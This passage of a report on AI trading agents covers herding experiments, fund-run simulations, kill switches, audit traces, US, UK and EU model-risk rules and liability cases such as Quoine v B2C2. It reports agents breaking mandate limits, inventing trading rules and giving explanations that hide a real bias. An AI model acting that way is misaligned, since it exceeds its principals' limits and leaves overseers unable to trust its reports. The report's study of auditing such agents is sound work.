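They also found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. This suggests that different instructions and holdings can lead copies of one model to trade in opposite directions. But a period with 400 sales and one purchase would also count, so the figure doesn't show that buying and selling were balanced. The test also didn't include a comparable group of human traders.

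### Do AI agents follow the crowd more than people do?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, repeats an experiment that other researchers ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Herding here means ignoring the signal to follow the majority.

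The AI agents followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In 0% to 9% of decisions, the agents ignored their signal and either made the same trade regardless of it or declined to trade, compared with about 20% for people. In the main comparison, when the agents traded against their signal, they went against the crowd.

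Following the crowd is sometimes wise, since earlier trades can reveal what other people know. In one version of their experiment, Hansen and Lee told the agents when following the crowd would be profitable. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm seeking profits has a reason to give its agents similar guidance, although in a real market nobody can be sure when that guidance is right.

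The agents also traded the wrong way in about a quarter of decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all of these decisions wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All four models tested are now old.

These results don't contradict those from DX Terminal Pro. Hansen and Lee gave agents different private signals and tested whether the agents ignored them. The DX agents mostly read the same public data, so they could buy the same token at the same time without ignoring any information. Simultaneous purchases affect a market the same way whether or not the agents ignored information to make them.

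### Learning algorithms and language models in a run on a fund

A working paper published by the European Central Bank suggests that the type of AI also matters. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. An investor who stays receives:

(50 − 1.25 × withdrawals) ÷ (50 − withdrawals) × 2 × strength of the investments

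The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry. If the strength is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 when the other 29 do. So it is sensible to stay if the others stay and to withdraw if they withdraw.

In this uncertain range, Q-learning algorithms all learned by trial and error to make the same choice. Language-model investors, all using DeepSeek's R1, disagreed about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. Their individual decisions were reasonable, but total withdrawals were hard to predict.

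The results changed when the fund could default and pay nothing. The language models calculated the average payoff and behaved much as before. The Q-learners withdrew too often, even when staying was better on average. After each result, they updated their estimate of an action's value:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

If the estimated payoff from staying is 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to about 0.94, below the payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The algorithm then mostly withdraws, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct its estimate. A risk agent trained this way could learn to liquidate too readily after a few bad outcomes.

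The language-model investors agreed more closely on when to withdraw when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund. More varied information doesn't guarantee more varied behaviour. The simulation used one language model and a very simple fund, so it is more useful for understanding how runs can start than for predicting how often they will.

### Project Logos and a market-wide kill switch

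Central banks are now trying to study these effects in a more realistic setting. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which language-model agents and rule-based programs manage portfolios under the same conditions. BIS, which serves central banks, is running the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to find out what makes agents buy or sell together. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had published no results. Its stated focus is portfolio managers, so it may not show what happens when risk agents liquidate other people's positions.

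In her June speech, Breeden suggested that this work could explore controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She did not propose a specific rule. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers to pause trading after a large price move.

The case for a market-wide switch is that no single firm can see the whole danger. In the example of 50 agents, each firm would leave its kill switch off because its own agent was behaving correctly. A market-wide pause after the first $100m of sales would give people time to check the news and find buyers. The switch could also stop copies of one faulty model at many firms before each firm found the fault itself.

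A pause can also trap people in losing positions, and traders who expect one may sell early to avoid this. If it stops only one of two linked markets, it can leave hedges incomplete, as a single firm's kill switch can. Crypto trades on many exchanges in different countries, and no authority can stop them all. A halt on one exchange could leave its liquidation software without a reliable price while the market keeps falling elsewhere.

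Stopping only faulty AI models would be particularly hard because a sell order may look the same to an exchange whether it comes from a language model, a fixed algorithm or a person. During the crash of October 2025, a switch that stopped only AI models would have left the exchanges' rule-based liquidations running. A pause triggered by extreme price moves is more practical because nobody has to identify the cause first. Regulators could add a power to suspend a particular model once they have evidence of a fault, but they would need to know which firms use it and how those firms would manage their open positions without it.

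## Records, validation and independent audit

A regulator needs evidence that a model is faulty before suspending it, and a principal needs similar evidence to learn why an agent lost money. An account statement may show that the agent bought a stock and lost $300,000, but it won't show what the mandate allowed that day, what the agent had read or whether the limit check was running.

### What a trace contains

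A trace is a record that links the principal's instruction to the agent's decision, the checks and the settled trade. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of an AI framework from FINOS, an open-source group for financial firms, calls for logs of an agent's actions, reasoning and decision factors in enough detail for forensic analysis. An auditor also needs records from outside the agent, including the limits in force, the result of each check and every change a person made.

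For each decision in DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues stored the user's settings, the full prompt, the model's response, the check result, the portfolio and the blockchain outcome together. The settings were also on the blockchain, which provided an authoritative record of what each user had asked for. The system made 7.5 million decisions and processed about 70 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or roughly 9,300 per decision. At four characters a token, that is about 280 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive, so storage cost is a weak reason to keep only summaries.

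Only about 4% of those decisions led to a blockchain transaction. A trace should include the rest, because holding a stock during a crash can cost as much as a bad purchase. It should also include rejected orders, which show how often the agent tried to break a limit.

The agent must not be able to edit the trace, and the settlement entry should come from the broker or exchange. A firm can detect later tampering by storing a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. This doesn't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it, so Kerviel's fictitious trades would have had valid fingerprints.

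### One disputed trade

Suppose an agent buys 50,000 shares of a company at $60 on a Tuesday. The company publishes bad results on Wednesday evening, the shares open at $54 on Thursday, and the agent sells at that price, losing $300,000. The principal says the agent broke its mandate, while the developer says the forecast was unlucky.

| Part of the trace | Entry for this trade |
|---|---|
| Mandate and limits in force | At most $5m in one company, or $1m in the two trading days before its results; reduce oversized orders to fit |
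| Model and prompt | Exact model version and settings; the full prompt, which includes the $1m rule |
| Inputs | Price of $60; news articles; results due on Wednesday evening |
| Proposed action | Buy $3m of shares; expected rise of 4% |
| Check results | Accepted under the $5m limit, using last quarter's results calendar |
| Order | 50,000 shares at $60 or less, sent on Tuesday at 15:10 |
| Settlement | 50,000 shares at $60, confirmed by the broker on Wednesday |
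| Human changes | An engineer switched off the calendar's automatic update on Monday, without approval |

The wrong forecast alone would have cost $100,000, because a working check would have cut the order to $1m. The other $200,000 is a control loss. The agent also failed to follow the $1m rule, although its prompt contained both the rule and the correct date. That instruction was only a soft control, and the check was supposed to catch the mistake. The check failed because the engineer had switched off its source of dates, which makes this an operating failure. The mandate was specific about the amount and the period.

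Changing one entry can change the finding:

| Different entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| The mandate says only "keep positions small before results" | The mandate is vague, and nobody can calculate a control loss |
| The mandate allows $5m at all times | The whole $300,000 is a prediction loss |
| The prompt leaves out the $1m rule | The agent didn't misread anything; the software that wrote the prompt omitted the rule |
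| The check cut the order to $1m, but the broker received $3m | The fault lies between the check and the broker |

The trace needs to include the whole prompt because an instruction's position can matter as much as its wording. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, the prompt placed users' high-priority strategies after general guidance about how often to trade. The earlier guidance still accounted for 68.6% of the agents' decisions not to trade. A list of active rules would have shown that the agents had received the users' strategies, but not why they failed to act on them.

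Some disputes come from the principal's own instructions. A DX user could ask an agent to hold a token permanently while setting the holding-style slider to short. If the agent sold, it would follow one instruction and break the other. Software can flag such a contradiction before trading starts. Users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. But users chose their own instructions, so those who wrote precise ones may have made better choices in general.

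### Testing a control's design and its operation

Auditors use a design test to check whether a control would achieve its purpose if it worked exactly as specified, and an operating test to check whether it worked throughout the period under audit. The limit on purchases before results could pass the design test and fail the operating test, as it did on that Tuesday.

To test the design, an auditor can list the ways an agent might end up holding more than $1m of a company's shares just before the company reports its results. The auditor then sends forbidden orders directly to the check in a test copy of the system, because an agent that works correctly might never produce them. The test environment must have no route to an exchange, or test data could lead to real trades, as happened at Knight Capital in 2011.

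| Attempt on the day before results | Correct response |
|---|---|
| One order for $1.2m | Reduce to $1m |
| Three orders for $400,000 within a second | Accept two and reduce the third to $200,000 |
| An order for $900,000 while $300,000 is pending | Reduce to $700,000 |
| Any purchase when the results date is missing | Reject |
| A request from the agent's login to raise the limit | Refuse and alert the supervisor |

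The specification has to settle these responses first. The mandate in the example doesn't say what to do if the results date is missing. That gap is a design failure, even though a check that accepts the order doesn't violate the specification. If the specification requires rejection and the code accepts the order anyway, the control isn't working as specified.

Passing every test in this environment doesn't show that the control worked in live trading. The test copy might have an up-to-date calendar while the live system uses an old one. For an operating test, the auditor can take the year's real orders, get the results dates from an independent source, recalculate the correct limit for each order and compare it with what the check did. Tuesday's purchase would then show up as a $3m order against a $1m limit.

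Auditors traditionally test a sample, which can easily miss short failures. In the study by Naja and colleagues, the agents' stops were off for 12 days. An auditor who checked 30 days chosen at random from the year would have about a 35% chance of missing all 12. Software can recalculate every order, so auditors have little reason to sample them. They can then spend their time on checks that are harder to automate, such as whether the person who approved a change had the authority to do so.

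*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that a company's policy against unapproved AI tools is only an instruction, and that governance requires auditable evidence that staff follow it. Similarly, a signed mandate and a diagram of the controls for a trading agent show at best how the agent is meant to be controlled, not whether the controls work.

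### What replay can establish

An auditor can replay a decision by giving the agent the same inputs again. A fixed algorithm with the same code, data and settings will normally produce the same order. A language model may not, because it usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones. Even with this randomness turned off, a model on a vendor's servers can give slightly different answers.

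Replay measures how often an agent would make a decision, but only the original response can show what it did on a particular occasion. Suppose an agent exceeded a $1m purchase limit and an auditor reruns the decision 100 times. If the agent exceeds the limit in 38 runs, its true rate of doing so under those conditions is probably between 28% and 48%, so the original mistake was not a rare event. If it never exceeds the limit, the rate is probably below 3%. The original purchase was then either a rare event or the result of something missing from the trace, such as an unrecorded change of model.

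The auditor can also change one input and run the decision again. If moving the $1m rule to the top of the prompt cuts the breaches from 38 to 6, the rule's position had a large effect. Barton and colleagues tested changes to their prompt this way before launch, using 3,000 saved scenarios and 60 runs for each level of a slider. With 60 runs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so tests of that size are better at detecting large effects than small ones.

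One such change concerned a token called DOGPANTS. The game periodically eliminated the least valuable token and compensated its holders. When DOGPANTS was being eliminated and its price crashed, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding might have paid more. The developers rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation before mentioning the crash. In an affected test group, the share of capital that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. The agents had misunderstood what they would be paid, but an auditor who saw only the sales might have blamed a bad price forecast.

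Replaying a long series of trades is less reliable than replaying a single trade. The longest-running DX agents made more than 6,000 decisions each. If the agent buys a different token on the first day of a replay, every later decision starts from a different portfolio. Starting each replayed decision from the recorded portfolio is more reliable. Even then, a replay can't show how the market would have reacted to a different order. Replay also becomes impossible if the vendor withdraws the model.

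### Why an agent's reasons are weak evidence

A trace usually contains the agent's own explanation, but treating that explanation as the cause of the trade is risky. In an experiment by Barton and colleagues' firm, researchers rebuilt trading situations from live data and swapped the tokens' names while rotating the market data, using 383 names and 18,560 model calls. The models chose tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data, so an investigator who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

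*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which studied language-model agents in a simulated market, is more trusting and treats their "inner monologues" as direct evidence that they chased rising prices during bubbles. Those monologues may well reflect what drove the trades, but they can't prove this by themselves. In Shkolnikov's test, described earlier, models gave plausible reasons even for choices made by random sampling. The paper also found that researchers can change the agents' tendencies by intervening. This is stronger evidence because it rests on what the agents did.

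Explanations can still help find possible faults. Barton and colleagues discovered the invented trading rules by reading the agents' explanations. The agents later cited such rules less often, but they could have made the same sales for the same reasons without mentioning a rule. To show that the decisions improved, the developers would have needed to compare the sales.

Suppose the agent in the disputed trade wrote that the results were still a week away. It might have misread the date, or it might have produced a convenient reason for a purchase it already favoured. The auditor can make the date more prominent and rerun the decision. If the agent still buys $3m, misreading the date probably did not cause the original purchase.

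### What SR 26-2 leaves uncovered

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011 as US banks' main guide to checking their models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

SR 26-2 describes how a bank should test a model, usually before first use, and then monitor it. It calls for "effective challenge" from people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. Internal auditors should judge whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, generally without repeating the validators' tests.

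The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 also excludes deterministic rule-based software, but only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. Applied to the parts of a trading system, the definition would probably work as follows:

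| Part of a bank's trading system | Within SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| Language-model agent that chooses trades | No |
| Machine-learning model that forecasts trading volume | Yes |
| Value-at-risk model | Yes |
| Fixed mean-reversion strategy | Yes, if it is complex enough |
| Check that rejects orders above $5m | No |

A bank could therefore deploy an agent whose decisions and hard limits the guidance does not cover, even though it covers the VaR model that feeds them. The guidance probably would not have covered Knight's order router either, since the router followed fixed instructions that were not based on financial theory.

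The exclusions don't exempt these systems from all oversight. SR 26-2 tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls the systems need, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The market access rule still requires brokers to limit their orders. Even for systems it covers, the guidance imposes little, because it sets no enforceable standards and the agencies say that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not complying. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30bn in assets, and it doesn't apply to hedge funds or to retail customers who run their own agents.

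The opinion article in American Banker accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor agents. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice published with the April guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, "in the near future". They appear not to have issued it by early December, nearly eight months later.

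### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November, its *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. The OCC (2026) says the framework is most relevant to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. Under the framework, risk depends on the consequences of failure, the authority given to the software and the degree of human oversight, so a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

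According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after any material change. These records cover much of what a trace needs. The framework has separate parts on testing, auditability and internal audit. It creates no new requirements and applies only to banks that the OCC supervises.

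State regulators have acted separately. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though many are small. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have gone further and asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI.

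### How the UK and EU differ

The UK's closest equivalent to SR 26-2 is SS1/23, a 2023 statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). It has no general exclusion for generative AI, and its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, so it could cover a language-model agent. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex fixed rules that materially affect business decisions, even if those rules aren't models.

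RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, covers investment firms whose software decides details of orders such as the timing, price or quantity. It applies whatever technique the software uses, and whether or not the software counts as a model.

| | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | US banks with over $30bn in assets | UK banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital | EU firms that trade by algorithm; the UK has its own copy |
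| Language-model trading agent | Excluded | Can be included | Included |
| Simple order limit | Excluded | Usually outside, unless part of something complex | Required |
| Independent check | Validation by people with enough independence | Independent validation | Internal audit of the yearly self-assessment, if the firm has auditors |
| Legal force | None of its own | Supervisory expectation | Law |

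Under RTS 6, a firm must assess its trading systems, algorithms, governance and emergency plans every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors examine it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must also run a yearly stress test at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. This test helps show whether the controls can cope with a burst of orders, but not whether an agent will follow its mandate.

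A self-assessment depends on the firm's willingness to find fault with itself. Knight's 2011 review confirmed that existing controls worked as intended but did not identify the controls the firm lacked. The FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls found uneven compliance, even though most firms understood RTS 6 well. A yearly assessment can also become outdated within weeks if a vendor replaces the agent's model. RTS 6 requires firms to test before a substantial update, but they can only do this if they know about the update.

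### Advertised agents that nobody can verify

Auditors may also have to establish whether an agent is making the decisions at all. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines crypto projects that advertise AI investment agents. The researchers began with about 1,900 AI-tagged projects, found 1,035 that fitted their definition of an investment agent, and studied 10 more closely.

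| What the project did | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Actively traded pooled money | 3 |
| Followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to earn interest | 2 |
| Gave advice or simulated trades | 5 |

Four of the 10 projects had public blockchain addresses, so outsiders could see their transactions. Even for these four, Yu and colleagues couldn't verify whether software had acted alone or a person had approved each transaction, because a public wallet shows the order and settlement parts of a trace but not the decision. None of the 10 projects therefore had independently verified autonomous trading, though some may well have traded autonomously.

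Yu and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of such agents don't trade autonomously, but their sample can't establish that. They chose the largest projects of each type instead of sampling at random, and the two passive projects may also move customers' money without approval. Interviews partly support the conclusion. The team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform where developers had launched more than 17,000 agents, said few were capable of advanced execution. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, which would have more reason to exaggerate the agents' abilities than to play them down.

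The agents often controlled little money compared with the excitement around them. Eliza, one of the three active traders, had a token worth $2.7bn at its peak. The agent's treasury peaked at about $23m and had fallen to about $139,000 by the end of November 2025.

A good trading record might not have helped the token's buyers either. In a partly overlapping group of 11 projects, which also included Eliza, the treasuries had gained a combined $34.3m, mostly on paper, while 925,323 wallets holding the projects' own tokens had lost a net $191.7m. The wallets' losses reflect the price of those tokens, which could fall even if the treasury made money. These estimates are based on daily balances, so a free transfer can be counted as a purchase. An audit of such an agent would need to establish who initiated each trade and whether the investors had any claim on the profits.

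Yu and colleagues recommend signed records that link each decision to its trade, or secure hardware that can prove which program was running. Either would make it easier to tell an autonomous agent from a person using its name, but an auditor would still need the mandate and the results of the checks to determine whether the agent had permission to make the trade.

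## Who answers for the loss

Even with a complete trace, who pays for a loss depends on what the firm promised, how carefully it acted and what it told its clients. Two clients can each lose $150,000 on the same day, and one may recover all of it while the other recovers nothing.

### Why the kind of loss matters in law

An investor who knew the risks usually bears a loss caused by a wrong prediction. In March 2025, a London judge rejected a €50m claim against a wealth manager because the losses came from market turmoil during the COVID-19 pandemic (Dourou, 2025, *Wealth Manager Beats €50M Investment Fraud Case*). The case didn't involve AI, but a client whose agent made an honest, permitted and unlucky bet would probably face the same result.

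A client has a better chance of recovering a loss when a control has failed. A firm that exceeds a $5m limit in the mandate has broken its contract, and one that carelessly lets a control fail may be liable for negligence. But if the firm took reasonable care and never promised the control would always work, it may owe nothing for a fault it couldn't have found.

Compensation requires a loss, but a regulator can impose a penalty without one. When clients have lost money, a firm may pay both compensation and a penalty, as Two Sigma did.

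### AXA Rosenberg: a hidden error in a risk model

AXA Rosenberg, a US investment manager, used a computer model to choose shares for pension funds and other institutions. A coding error entered the model in April 2007, according to InvestmentNews' *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*. The SEC (2011) found that the error disabled one of the model's main components for managing risk. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's creator, learned of the error in June 2009. He told others to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately, and in October he denied to the board that the model had any significant errors.

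Clients had already complained about poor returns. The firm blamed other causes and said the model was controlling risk correctly, presenting a loss from faulty risk control as a loss from poor predictions. It told the SEC about the error in March 2010, after learning that an inspection was coming, and told clients in April.

The error affected more than 600 client portfolios, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*. The payments were:

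| Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg firms | $217m | Compensation for clients' losses |
| AXA Rosenberg firms | $25m | Penalty |
| Barr Rosenberg | $2.5m | Penalty, along with a lifetime ban from the securities industry |

Rosenberg neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm agreed to pay investors a further $65m to settle a separate lawsuit, subject to court approval, as Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reported. The firm's assets under management fell from about $70bn at the end of 2009 to $29bn in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

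If the firm had corrected the error and told clients in June 2009, any dispute would mostly have been about whether it had been careless. Concealing the error made it a fraud case. It also increased the clients' losses, because the model kept running with the component missing.

### Quoine v B2C2: 13 trades that no person chose

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns trades between computer programs at about 250 times the market price. Quoine ran a crypto exchange and did about 98% of its market-making, which means posting offers to buy and sell so that customers have someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the alert for that fault was switched off.

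By 19 April, few orders were left on Quoine's exchange. This distorted the valuation of two customers' accounts, and Quoine's software wrongly flagged that the customers might not be able to repay the ETH they had borrowed. The software then automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its own software with a fallback price of 10 BTC per ETH for when it had too few orders to work from. The exchange matched the purchases with B2C2's offers, although the market rate had been about 0.04 BTC per ETH.

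The two customers paid about 3,093 BTC for 309 ETH that would normally have cost about 12 BTC. The difference of roughly 3,080 BTC was a control loss. One customer had only 13.5 BTC, but Quoine's software didn't check the balance before committing that customer to pay about 3,000 BTC.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's rules that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. A court may also intervene if the other side should have known and behaved unfairly.

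Four of the five judges ruled that Quoine broke its contract with B2C2. Since no person knew about the trades as they happened, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the software and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from it. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual markets. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

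The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of them. Boonen had effectively concluded that there was a breakdown the next morning, when he sent an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and argued that traders who use them don't accept every result of an obvious breakdown. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a person reviewing the trades, because both sides had chosen automated trading without asking for a right of review.

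The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, which matters if they resell within seconds of buying. Mance would have protected anyone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith, but his test is harder to apply when a price is 20% from the market rate than when it is 250 times that rate. An exchange can avoid much of the difficulty by stating in its rules how far from the market rate a price must be before it will cancel a trade.

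### When no programmer foresaw the choice

The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 BTC himself, so his reasons were relevant. If a language-model agent had offered ETH at that price, there might have been no person who chose it. The model's developer may never have thought about crypto trading, and the engineer who wrote the prompt may only have asked for "good prices".

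Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) pointed out that the original trial ruling left open a different outcome when software acts independently of its programmers. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

Part of the majority's test would still work, because it includes what the person running the software learns before the trade. If a supervisor knows that the exchange is malfunctioning and lets the agent exploit it, the firm can't claim ignorance. But a supervisor who never looks may learn nothing, so the test could favour firms that supervise badly. The court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but that rule doesn't cover ordinary inattention.

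The agent's trace could make the question harder. Suppose it contains "the exchange seems broken, so offer ETH at 10 BTC". If an employee had written this, a court might well treat the firm as knowing the exchange seemed broken. But if the agent wrote it, no person at the firm had the thought, and a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted. Mance's test doesn't depend on what happened inside the software, so it fits language models better, at least when the price is extreme.

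### Tyndaris v VWM: a stop-loss that worked as set

*Tyndaris v VWM* could have produced an English judgment on losses from an AI-run account. In 2017, the Hong Kong investor Li Kin-kan wanted a fund that would trade without human emotion. His company, VWM, hired the investment manager Tyndaris to run an account using K1, a system that estimated investors' mood from news and social media. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) reports that the account reached $2.5bn, of which $250m was Li's money and the rest was leverage from Citigroup.

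On 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5bn of S&P 500 futures. Higher-than-expected inflation pushed the index down and triggered a 1.4% stop-loss, and the account lost $20.5m. The index recovered within hours. Since 1.4% of $1.5bn is $21m, the stop seems to have worked as set. Under the formula for control loss, the whole $20.5m was a prediction loss.

VWM demanded a halt to trading after losing about $22m in total. Tyndaris sued for about $3m in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented K1. Li said Tyndaris had told him that K1 would use deep learning to set a suitable stop-loss each day. The salesman, Raffaele Costa, said he had told Li that humans would set it. The founder of 42.cx, the Austrian company that developed K1, said the system only produced signals and that Tyndaris decided how to use them.

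If Tyndaris had promised in the contract that K1 would set the stop, a court would have had to estimate what the account would have lost with the promised system. A wider stop might have avoided the loss that day but lost more on another. Damages for misrepresentation in English law instead aim to put the investor in the position it would have been in without the false statement. If VWM could show that it would never have invested, it might recover the whole $22m, including losses from ordinary wrong predictions. A firm that exaggerates its agent's abilities may therefore have to pay for market risk that the client would otherwise have borne.

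The parties settled in May 2020, so the court never ruled on these issues, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). Simmons & Simmons had already doubted that a court would accept "the computer did it" as a defence. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's similar suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website.

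Regulators can also punish exaggerated claims. Debevoise's *SEC Announces Settled Charges Against Rimar Capital Entities and Owner* (2024) describes how the SEC used existing securities laws against a company that misled investors about its use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing."

### Dividing one loss among five parties

In the earlier example, the mandate capped a position at $5m and required a sale after a 3% fall. The agent bought $12m, the stop failed, and the price fell 8%. The loss was $960,000, of which $150,000 would have occurred even with working controls.

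Suppose the principal was a charity, and a UK investment firm ran the agent using an AI company's model. One of the firm's engineers had switched off the limit check. The firm's head of trading had seen two alerts about this and ignored them. The broker had agreed to carry out the stop, but its software failed. The contracts could change the result, but English law would probably divide responsibility as follows.

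| Party | Responsibility | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charity (principal) | Accepted the market risk within the mandate | $150,000 |
| Investment firm | Broke the mandate | $810,000, less anything it recovers from the broker |
| Broker | Failed to carry out the stop | Between $250,000 and $600,000, payable to the firm |
| Model developer | Supplied the model without promising that it would obey limits | Probably nothing |
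| Head of trading | Ignored the alerts | Possibly a fine or ban, but no payment to the charity |

The charity's contract is with the investment firm, so the charity can claim the full $810,000 from the firm without first working out how much of the loss each control caused. The firm can't avoid the claim by blaming its suppliers, because RTS 6 makes a firm fully responsible for meeting the regulation's requirements even when it buys or outsources the software.

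The firm and the broker would then argue over the $350,000 loss that would not have occurred without both failures. The broker could say that its fault would have cost only $250,000 if the firm had respected the $5m limit. The firm could reply that the broker knew the position was $12m, on which the failed stop cost $600,000. A court would probably consider the contract and what loss the broker could have foreseen, rather than split the $350,000 equally. Many brokers also cap their liability, which could leave the firm with most of the loss.

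The developer's position would change if it had promised to keep the same model version and then replaced it without notice. The charity's would change if its own finance director had told the firm to ignore the cap.

A retail customer who connects their own agent to a brokerage account is both the principal and the deployer. That customer would bear any loss caused by a missing limit, unless the brokerage or the developer had broken a promise or a legal duty. When Nik Pash's agent, Lobstar Wilde, gave away its tokens, he had no investment firm to sue.

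### Making a named manager responsible

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes individuals answerable to regulators for the parts of a financial firm they run. It began with banks in 2016 and covered most other regulated firms by the end of 2019. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior roles, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities.

To penalise a senior manager under the regime's "duty of responsibility", the regulator has to show three things:

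1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for that part of the business.
3. The manager failed to take steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

If the head of trading in the example holds such a role, the two ignored alerts would make the third point fairly easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove against a manager who had required tests, set hard limits and responded promptly to alerts. The manager doesn't have to predict each choice the agent makes. But it is well known that language models can behave unexpectedly, so "nobody could have foreseen it" would be a poor excuse for deploying one without limits.

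Using an outside supplier doesn't remove the duty to supervise. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised a supplier properly. The supplier had worked on a 2018 computer migration that left many customers unable to use their accounts.

The UK regime also covers more junior staff. A firm must certify at least once a year that the people who approve or monitor its trading algorithms are fit to do so. None of this directly compensates the client, who still has to claim against the firm.

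Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), has taken a similar position on firms. Raymond Chan, its head of enforcement, said at a 2026 conference that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused problems with a bank's internal controls (The Standard, 2026). He was discussing AI agents and fraud, not trading, but the principle would apply equally to a bank's trading controls. It doesn't make the bank liable for losses from wrong predictions.

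### Which rules bind and which only advise

| Place | Binding rules | Guidance and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Senior Managers Regime; UK copy of RTS 6 | PRA statement on model risk; draft legal statement on AI harms |
| EU | RTS 6; AI Act | ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading |
| US | Market access rule; laws against fraud and breaches of duty | SR 26-2, which excludes agents; OCC framework for examiners |
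| Hong Kong | Banking and securities laws | HKMA's stated position; securities regulator's 2024 circular on language models |
| Singapore | Banking and securities laws | Framework for agentic AI; proposed guidelines for financial firms |
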